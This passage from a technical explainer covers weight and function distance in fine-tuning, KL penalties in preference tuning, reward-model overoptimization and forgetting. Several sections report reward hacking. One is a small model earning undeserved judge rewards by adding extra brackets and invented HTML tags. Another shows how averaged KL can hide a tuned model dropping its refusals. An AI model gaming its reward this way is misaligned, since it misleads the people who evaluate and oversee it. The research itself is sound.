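In the main run, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They measured function distance as the square root of the mean squared difference in output probabilities. They compared it with weight distance at three scales: from one weight update to the next, from one epoch (a full pass through the training images) to the next, and from the random starting weights to the current ones.

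Early in training, a given change in the weights came with a large change in the outputs. The ratio of function distance to weight distance then fell and leveled off around epoch 60, when the error on test images stopped improving. Both the weights and the outputs were still changing at that point.

Weight distance and function distance, measured from the start of training, rose together, though not at a constant rate. The distances between successive updates correlated well late in training but less well early on, when the network was learning fastest. The distances between successive epochs correlated negatively for most of the run, so the function tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further.

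Some of these details depend on the training recipe. Without batch normalization, the weights moved further for the same change in outputs. Removing weight decay as well made them move even further, and the function distance between epochs grew over the run instead of shrinking. But the ratio between weight distance and function distance changed during training in every version, including one trained on handwritten digits.

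Benjamin and colleagues also trained three copies of a network from different random weights on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The copies started far apart in weight space and moved further apart during training. They started in almost the same place in function space, because randomly initialized networks compute roughly the same function on average, then followed nearly the same path and separated only late in training. All three fit the training images perfectly and classified about half of the test images correctly. Their weights alone would suggest that the three had little in common, partly because of weight symmetries.

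*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase et al., 2025) found a similar gap in language models, using public checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of the Pythia models. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared weight distance from a given checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, while KL divergence grew roughly as the 0.2 power. Ten times as many steps therefore meant about ten times the squared weight distance but only 1.6 times the KL. The exponent for KL ranged from 0.15 in the smallest model, with 410 million weights, to 0.33 in the largest, with 6.9 billion.

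Kishino and colleagues suggest that symmetries explain this too, since weights can drift a long way among settings that compute nearly the same function. They call the analysis preliminary. Results from late pretraining are also a poor guide to fine-tuning, where training on a new task pushes the weights in directions that change the outputs.

### Penalizing function distance directly

If function distance is what matters, one can put it in the loss. Benjamin and colleagues tried this on scrambled digits, the kind of test that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used for elastic weight consolidation. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned eight scramblings in turn. Along the way, it kept 1,024 images from earlier tasks, together with the outputs it had given for them when it finished learning each task. The loss on a new task B was

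loss on B + (λ/2) × (distance between current and stored outputs)

with λ = 1.3. They then tracked accuracy on the first scrambling as the network learned the other seven.

With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task almost completely. The function penalty preserved performance on that task better than either elastic weight consolidation or retraining on the same 1,024 images with their correct labels. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that retraining overfits the small set of stored images. Stored outputs also hold more information than labels because they include the probability the network assigned to each wrong answer.

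But one weight-based method, synaptic intelligence, did better than the function penalty. It estimates each weight's importance from how much that weight helped to lower the loss during training. A good enough estimate of importance can evidently make up for measuring distance in weight space, at least on this test. Storing importance estimates takes memory, though. For a network of this size, elastic weight consolidation stores about 1.15 million extra numbers, as many as there are pixels in 1,465 digit images.

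They also penalized the change in function at every update while a network learned a single task. The penalty helped a recurrent network that read digits one pixel at a time, but on CIFAR-10 it did not improve the final result at the same learning rate. In a small digit classifier, the penalty nearly stopped the function from changing, while the weights kept drifting.

### A small change in a large matrix

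In the two-weight model, a short move had a large effect because one weight was fifty times as sensitive as the other. In large networks, this can happen even when no weight is unusually sensitive.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a matrix W of about 16.8 million weights. If we draw each weight at random with variance 1/4096, a typical weight has magnitude about 1/64. The Frobenius norm of W, which is the L2 norm of all its weights, is then √(4096² / 4096) = 64. W roughly preserves the length of a typical input, so if x has length 1, Wx has length about 1.

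Now change the weights by a matrix of norm 1, or 1.6% of 64. Let the change be the rank-one matrix uxᵀ, where u is any vector of length 1. Its effect on the output for x is

(uxᵀ)x = u(xᵀx) = u

which is as long as the output itself. If u points in the opposite direction to Wx, the layer's output for x drops to roughly zero. If we instead spread a change of norm 1 over the matrix at random, its contributions to each output mostly cancel, and the output for x moves by only about 1/64 of its length.

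| | Original matrix | Change aligned with x | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral norm | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Length of its output for x | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Length of its output for an unrelated input | 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

L2-SP penalizes both changes equally. The last row shows why output measurements can also easily miss the aligned change. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a change that can wipe out the layer's response to x would barely affect its outputs on inputs unrelated to x.

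Gradient descent produces weight changes aligned with a layer's inputs. For a single training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is an error signal multiplied by the transpose of the layer's input, so it has rank one and is aligned with that input. The gradient for a batch is an average of such matrices. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, measured the stable rank of this average, a count of the directions that carry most of a matrix's size, in networks 300 units wide. It could have been as high as 300, but it stayed below 10 even for large batches. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that LoRA could adapt GPT-3 with a rank of one or two.

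Yang and colleagues therefore argue for measuring updates by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. The aligned change is half the size of W by that measure but 1.6% of it by the Frobenius norm. The relative Frobenius change needed to replace an output shrinks as one over the square root of the layer's width, so it would be 0.8% in a layer 16,384 units wide. The same percentage change in the weights can therefore change the output more in a larger model.

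The spectral norm measures how much a weight change affects the input it affects most, whether or not any real input resembles that one. A change that ruins an important behavior can therefore have the same spectral norm as one that affects only nonsense inputs.

### Lazy training

In the theory of very wide networks, tiny changes to each weight can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a model's output is the sum of n terms aᵢhᵢ, divided by √n, where the weights aᵢ and the unit activities hᵢ are all about 1 in size. Shifting each aᵢ by 1/√n in the direction that raises the output adds about 1/n per term, so the output rises by about 1 however large n is. With a million units, each weight moves by only about a thousandth of its size.

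*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls training "lazy" when a network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Training can then bring the loss to zero while barely changing the weights. The paper attributes this mainly to how the model is scaled, whereas earlier work had linked it to networks having far more weights than they need. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) adds that infinitely wide networks need not be lazy, and that non-lazy ones can perform better.

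Function distance would be easy to predict if networks trained in the lazy regime. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) shows that as a lazy network gets wider, the curvature of its output with respect to the weights becomes negligible next to the gradient. The squared distance between outputs would then be an exact quadratic function of the weight changes, and one matrix computed at the start would be enough to calculate it for changes of any size within this regime. Practical networks usually learn new internal features, which this approximation leaves out.

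Yang and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, with widths from 16 to 4,096, to tell airplanes from cars in 200 images. Both kinds reached almost zero training loss. In the lazy networks, the relative change in the hidden features shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the width. In the others, it stayed about the same at every width. The relative change in the weights of these other networks also stayed about the same when measured by spectral norm, but it shrank with width when measured by Frobenius norm, which made it look as if the weights of the wider networks had hardly moved.

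These experiments started from random weights rather than pretrained ones, so the exact rates may not carry over to fine-tuning. The reason that updates align with inputs still applies, because the gradient for one example has rank one whatever the weights are.

### The Lipschitz bound

A bound on weight distance can still guarantee something about function distance:

function distance ≤ L × weight distance

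Here L is the Lipschitz constant, which was about 50 for the refusal score in the two-weight model. For a network with many layers, such a constant exists only if the weights and inputs stay within fixed limits. Within those limits, the inequality holds for every input, including untested ones, for which a function distance measured on sample prompts gives no guarantee.

One can derive the bound layer by layer. Let h be a layer's input, W its weights, and Δ the change in each, and measure matrices by spectral norm. Yang and colleagues use the inequality

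change in output ≤ ‖ΔW‖·‖h‖ + ‖W‖·‖Δh‖ + ‖ΔW‖·‖Δh‖

The first term is the effect of the new weights on the old input. The other two come from changes in earlier layers. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the inequality also holds with ReLUs between the layers.

Multiplying these limits together can make the bound far too loose. For example, we can apply 30 of the random matrices above in a row, with no ReLUs, and change only the first. These matrices keep a typical vector at about its original length, so the change comes out about as large as it went in. But each later matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound allows the change to double 29 times, growing by a factor of about 540 million. To guarantee that the output moves by less than 1%, the bound would limit the change in the first matrix to 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 1/64 are a hundred times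 further apart than that, so no weight of typical size could change at all.

Bounds in statistical theory can be looser still. *SMART Fine-tuning Factor Augmented Neural Lasso* (2026) uses a constant that includes the network's width plus one, raised to the power of its depth plus one. With five hidden layers of 100 units, this factor alone is about a trillion. That doesn't matter in a proof about how errors shrink as data grows, but it makes the bound too loose to give a developer a usable limit.

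The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case at every layer, where each layer turns the change into exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Yang and colleagues find that the inequality for a single layer is fairly accurate for real training updates, because these updates line up with the layer's inputs. But their claim is about how the quantities grow with width, and it leaves out constant factors, like the 2 in this example, which build up over many layers.

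Keeping every layer's spectral norm close to 1 would tighten the bound. Over 29 layers, a norm of 1.01 gives a growth factor of 1.3, and a norm of 1.1 gives a factor of 16. But this constraint limits what the network can compute, and a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model has to accept its existing norms.

Another way is to replace the worst case with sensitivities measured on real inputs, as the Fisher matrix does. This gives up the guarantee for untested inputs, but the estimate can be very accurate for small changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared such predictions with measured changes in output for 11 language models, and the median ratio between the two was 1.000. The predictions were for small changes to the models' internal activity, not to their weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory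 and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) separates the effect of changing one Pythia model's weights into a quadratic part, which the Fisher matrix describes, and a fourth-order part, which appears when a method samples weights further away.

Approximations of the Fisher matrix that save compute can also be badly wrong. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a forecast made with one of how much a weight change would alter a language model's outputs was too low by a factor of 196 to 383. The likely cause was averaging the gradients over 1,024 tokens before squaring them. Gradients that point in different directions cancel in the average, which can make the matrix about a thousand times too small.

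### Cheaper estimates of function distance

Measuring function distance directly requires inputs to run the networks on, and a developer may no longer have the old data. Dhawan and colleagues use summary statistics in place of that data. Their method treats each ReLU as a random switch that is on as often as the unit was active on the original data. It then computes the expected difference in outputs from the mean and covariance of the inputs. Unlike the second-order formula, it keeps the interactions between weights in different layers. On sequences of image tasks, it was competitive with methods that store many examples.

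For language models, the usual estimate of reverse KL averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over answers sampled from the tuned model. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative although KL never is. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) also sample answers, but they compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every token and add up the results. This adds little computation because both models produce these distributions anyway.

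The test compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the usual method gave an estimate of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The proposed method gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples for the same precision. A popular alternative whose estimates can't be negative gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It uses the starting model's probability of an answer divided by the tuned model's. That ratio becomes enormous when the sample includes a negative review, which the starting model often wrote and the tuned model almost never does.

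*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes each model by the log-probabilities it assigns to 10,000 fixed texts. If two models are similar enough, the variance across texts of the difference between their log-probabilities is about twice the KL divergence between them. This made it possible to compare 1,018 models, which form more than half a million pairs, with only one pass per model. *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (Oyama, Kishino and colleagues, 2025) got similar accuracy from about half as many texts by favoring those on which models differ most.

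With this method, Kishino and colleagues found a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte of text between 66 fine-tuned models and their starting models. Random pairs of models from the same family were 0.95 apart. Rounding a model's weights to four bits, a common way to save memory, gave 0.49, more than fine-tuning. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) computed KL token by token and found a median of 0.108 nats per token for four-bit rounding. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.04 bits per byte, less than a tenth of the 0.49 above. The models and texts differed, and the variance used in the first method gives heavy weight to a few texts on which two models strongly disagree, so the two methods' figures are not directly comparable.

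Even an accurate KL is hard to interpret. Felicio compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies and counted how often the most likely next token changed. This rate was close to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The median ratio was 1.05, so a distance of 0.02 meant that about 2% of the top tokens had changed. The rate scaled only with the square root of KL, by a factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. These results may not hold for fine-tuning, because it pushes the model toward particular answers, whereas compression narrows the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it widens it.

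An average over general text can also hide a change in one kind of behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests for particular dispositions, such as self-interest, by asking a fine-tuned model a fixed set of questions and counting how often its answers are aligned. Even with a model whose answers varied little, the smallest change the test could reliably detect using 30 basic questions was about 3 percentage points.

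## KL penalties in preference tuning

Benjamin and colleagues added function distance to the loss of small image classifiers. Chatbot developers do much the same when they tune language models on human preferences, with KL divergence as the distance. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s, and its use on language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. Preference tuning rewards a language model for outputs that score well under a reward model, which imitates human judgments imperfectly. The main purpose of the KL penalty was to limit how far training could exploit the reward model's mistakes, rather than to prevent forgetting.

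### From comparisons to a penalized reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe three steps. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers first produces a model that can follow instructions. This model, and not the raw pretrained one, becomes the reference model. It then writes two answers to each of many prompts, people mark the answer they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits those choices. The usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

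P(people prefer A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

so a score difference of 1 means that people prefer A 73% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

This is the reverse KL, averaged over the training prompts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model learned from the reference model's answers, so its scores are least reliable for answers that the reference model would rarely write. Without the penalty, the tuned model might also settle on a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

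### What the penalized model converges to

The best possible model under this objective has a simple formula. For one prompt, let π(y) be the tuned model's probability of answer y and π₀(y) the reference model's. The objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

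This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the square brackets don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

If π* is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the normalizer Z, the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the tuned model π, and the KL is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.4, so the second answer's unnormalized probability rises from 0.1 to 0.74 while the first stays at 0.9. After normalizing, the second answer has a probability of 45%. At β = 0.1, its unnormalized probability rises to 2,203 and its normalized probability is 99.96%.

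Tuning multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward difference/β). At β = 0.1, an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times reaches even odds with a reward advantage of 1.38, and one that is ten times rarer needs only 0.23 more. A penalty that looks strict on common answers can still allow a very rare one to become likely if the reward model overrates it enough.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. L2-SP also amounts to a prior, but over weights instead of answers.

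### The same β in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β ln Z

The Bradley-Terry assumption uses only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward Z cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives a loss for each pair in which people preferred A to B:

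−ln sigmoid( β [ ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

This loss has no KL term, but β still has the same effect. If people prefer the second answer in the example 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the term in square brackets equals 1/β. At β = 0.1, that term is 10, which again gives the second answer a probability of 99.96%.

The equivalence assumes enough comparisons to estimate the 73%. If each pair appears only once, with one winner, the loss keeps falling as the bracket grows, whatever the value of β, so the formula sets no stopping point. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can become less likely, as long as B falls further, while the model shifts probability toward answers that nobody compared.

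### KL and L2-SP side by side

Both penalties tie a model to its starting point. By the second-order formula given earlier, they differ for small weight changes only in that KL weights those changes by the Fisher matrix. Shenfeld and colleagues note that elastic weight consolidation can therefore approximate KL minimization. But it computes the Fisher matrix on the old task, whereas the KL term in preference tuning is computed on the new prompts.

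| | L2-SP | KL penalty in preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small moves | ½‖Δ‖² | ½ Δᵀ F Δ |
| Large moves | Grows with the square of the distance, without limit | Levels off once the model's behavior has fully switched |
| Inputs | Uses none, so it restrains behavior on all of them indirectly | Training prompts, in proportion to their frequency |
| Swapping or rescaling units without changing outputs | Raises the penalty | Costs nothing |
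| Extra work | One subtraction per weight | Running the reference model on every answer |

The two-weight model shows the difference for large moves. Lowering w1 by 0.2 gave an L2-SP penalty of 0.02 and a reverse KL of 4.93 nats. Lowering it by another 0.2 quadruples the L2-SP penalty to 0.08 but raises the KL only to 5.01, its maximum here, because the model by then always complies. At that point the KL penalty barely pulls the weights back toward the start, since a small step back would barely change the outputs, whereas L2-SP pulls harder the further the weights have moved.

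With LoRA, neither penalty needs a second copy of the weights, but the KL penalty still needs a second pass through the network. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so that pass can be done once, before training begins.

### What an average over prompts hides

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and this request makes up one in 10,000 training prompts. If tuning lowers the refusal rate to 1%, the KL on that prompt is 0.98 × ln 99, or 4.5 nats. Averaged over all the prompts, it is 0.00045 nats. Raising the probability of one of two equally likely responses from 50% to 51.5% on every prompt would produce the same average, so the average alone would give a developer no reason to worry.

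The prompt's rarity matters in training because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If the network could adjust each answer separately, rarity wouldn't matter, because the prompt's reward also counts for only one part in 10,000. At β = 0.1, the reversal would still require the reward model to score compliance 0.92 higher than refusal. With shared weights, a change could slightly improve answers to the other prompts, for an average reward gain of 0.001 after their KL penalty, and also reverse the refusals. The KL penalty for the reversal is 0.000045. Even if the reward model scores refusals a full point higher, the lost reward subtracts only another 0.0001, so the change still improves the objective.

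The KL penalty is computed only on training prompts. If a model trained on math problems began complying with every dangerous request, that change would not add to the penalty. Any protection against it has to come indirectly, through weights that affect the model's responses to both kinds of prompt.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found some protection of this kind. They fine-tuned chat models on mathematics and programming, then tested other behavior, such as truthfulness and refusal. In two of the models, those scores moved by an average of 4.7 percentage points without a penalty and 2.3 with a KL penalty at β = 0.5. The penalty also shrank some improvements, because KL measures change whether or not it is harmful.

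### Too much optimization against a flawed reward

The penalty's main purpose is to limit exploitation of the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well it does this for models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained language models against the smaller reward models.

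The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score followed

gold score = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If training continues to e² times the KL at the peak, about 7.4 times, the formula puts the gold score back where it started. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

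These results suggest stopping at the right KL. A KL penalty is one way to do that, but it did no better than ending training sooner. At any given KL, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the smaller model's score, which widened the gap between apparent and real improvement. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

They also warned against using KL to compare methods. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score improves the result without any training, with a KL of 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL for a similar gain. A change can also add KL without affecting the reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL.

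### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, no limit on KL is small enough to rule out policies that exploit them. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

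Suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. One answer in a trillion then scores above a million, and suppose that these scores are entirely errors. A tuned model that gives such answers once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Almost every user gets answers of the same quality as before. Choosing rarer and more overrated answers gives the same gain with even less KL. If the tail is light, with probability e⁻ᵗ instead of 1/t², raising the average by 10 requires at least 7.6 nats.

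The KL penalty can be sufficient when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β raises the true quality of answers without limit if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of that quality, and quality itself is light-tailed with no upper limit. The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for token strings that one of the models overrated. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

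This is reassuring about the models Kwa and colleagues tested, but real errors are probably not independent of quality, and other sources of reward might have heavier tails. However, the proof shows only that exploits with low KL exist, and they think reward and KL would more likely both grow during training. Capping the reward also blocks the exploit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept the objection and replace the KL penalty with Rényi divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, while Rényi divergence averages a power of that ratio. At order 2 it is ln Σ π(y)²/π₀(y). In the example above, where the overrated answers have become ten million times more likely, the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats, about 30,000 times the KL. They prove that a limit on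 Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like 1/t². This bounds how far the flawed reward can rise but doesn't guarantee better answers.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights against a small reward model and tested it with a stronger one. To give the rewards heavy tails, they raised them to the sixth power or higher. The stronger reward model's score rose under both penalties, then collapsed with KL and leveled off with Rényi divergence. But the heavy tails were artificial, and open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Also, β was fixed at 1 in every run and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty.

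Exploitation within a KL limit doesn't require heavy tails. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a small KL keeps exploits rare only if the reference model rarely uses them. With a limit of 1 nat, an exploit can grow from one in a million of the reference model's answers to about 9.5% of the tuned model's, or from 1% to 36%.

### Which rewards need the penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with a penalty on the squared length of the reward's gradient. The gradient penalty favors regions of weight space where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. Their theory predicts that reward models are more accurate in these regions, though language models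 don't strictly meet its assumptions.

| Source of reward | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
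| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The first two rows show the share of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer, and the others show accuracy on school math problems. The KL penalty helped whenever another model supplied the reward. It helped most with the larger model and a language-model judge, where the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when trained without a penalty. Without the penalty, the smaller model learned to earn undeserved rewards from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the KL penalty made no meaningful difference to the larger model and limited the smaller model's improvement.

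This is better evidence for the KL penalty than Gao and colleagues found. Ackermann and colleagues stopped their reward-model runs early, and the penalty still helped. But another of their experiments makes it less clear why the penalty helps. They replaced the reference model with the current model at regular intervals, which lets the tuned model drift any distance from the original over several rounds. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-weight model's win rate from 62% to 78%, and lowering β alone did not raise it as much. Staying close to the original model can't explain the gain, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to the same preference for flat regions.

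Training a reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers can also make the KL penalty unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), an ordinary reward model worked much better with the penalty than without it. After the reward model received this further training, the penalty only excluded good fine-tuned models that were far from the reference model.

### Reasoning models that drop the penalty

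Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A program can often check their final answers, so many recipes use no learned reward model. A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. Its original version includes a KL term, but several recipes from 2025 and 2026 leave it out:

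- ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed it in *DAPO* (2025), on the grounds that long reasoning takes the model far from its starting point anyway, which makes the restriction unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025) follows them.
- Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) gives the same reason and adds that the reference copy isn't worth its computing cost.
- For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, the reason was memory. The two models together did not fit on the developers' two GPUs.

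Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as further examples, but say that Kimi's developers kept the KL term to stabilize training. DeepSeek also kept it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), varying its strength by domain. A weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics and some other domains.

A large shift from the starting model justifies dropping the KL penalty only if the reward is hard to exploit and the starting model has no behavior worth protecting. DAPO largely met both conditions, because it checked answers against known solutions and started from a raw pretrained model, which had no trained refusals to lose. A developer who applies the same recipe to a finished assistant still has a reward that is hard to exploit, but could lose the assistant's trained refusals.

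Accuracy figures don't establish whether the KL penalty helps. In one comparison on a small Qwen3 model, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were rare and came only at the end. But that term measured distance from a recent snapshot of the model, so it kept each update small without tying the model to its original behavior.

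Even recipes that keep the KL term may not penalize the intended divergence. Classic preference tuning subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, but GRPO adds it to the loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. GRPO estimates the penalty with the nonnegative formula that proved so noisy in Amini and colleagues' test. The estimate's average is the reverse KL, but training follows its gradient, which *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows is that of the forward KL on fresh samples. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers found that this could make training unstable and corrected the formula. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the version with the correct reverse-KL gradient performed best on the training task and on others.

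Even a very weak penalty affects how the model divides probability among correct answers. Suppose a problem has only two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal probabilities approach 75% and 25% as β approaches zero, preserving the three-to-one ratio. When β is exactly zero, every split between the two is equally good. In the mathematical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training with no penalty puts all the probability on whichever valid approach was most likely at the start.

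Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained this way moved less in KL than models that learned the same tasks through SFT. They attribute this to on-policy training, which can only reinforce answers the model already gives with some probability, whereas SFT can pull the model toward answers it would almost never have written.

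## Which distance predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model less in KL than SFT does, and they use this to explain why it also forgets less. They argue that KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on inputs from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, regardless of the training algorithm. In their experiments, weight distance was a much worse predictor, although the detailed comparison comes from a toy network.

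### Forgetting at equal new-task performance

A model that learns less of a new task usually forgets less too, so comparing two training methods is fair only at equal performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old abilities.

The language model was Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, and the new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT, stronger models wrote the answers to the mathematics and chemistry questions. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Forgetting meant lower scores on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. In a fourth experiment, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights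 learned to pick up a can in simulation, and forgetting meant getting worse at opening and closing drawers.

The old abilities barely changed as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, but they declined with SFT. The decline was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in the old abilities. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights.

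### A toy network with many correct answers

Searching for a predictor takes far more training runs than is practical with a language model, so the same researchers built a small test called ParityMNIST. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

In the digit task, the network answers with one of ten digit labels, and any label with the same parity (even or odd) as the digit counts as correct. Many output distributions are therefore equally accurate, just as many chatbot answers can be equally good. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, while SFT used one arbitrary choice of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Each method produced about 500 networks, counting copies saved partway through training.

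When the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digit images, the networks from both methods fell along a single curve. The table gives R² for forward KL and the other measures, where R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
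| L2 distance between output probabilities on the new task | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L1 and L2 | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The plain L2 distance that L2-SP penalizes is not on this list. The Fisher-weighted version's failure is more surprising, because the researchers computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so the distance should track how much the outputs on clothing change, according to the local formula. Many of these networks had probably moved too far for the formula to hold.

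The L2 distance between output probabilities predicted forgetting slightly worse than the two best weight measures, so measuring outputs isn't enough either. Unlike L2, KL compares probabilities as ratios. With two possible outputs, lowering the probability of one from 50% to 45% gives almost the same L2 distance as lowering it from 5% to 0.05%, but the forward KL is 0.005 nats in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

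For the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and his coauthors attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Labels chosen for low KL

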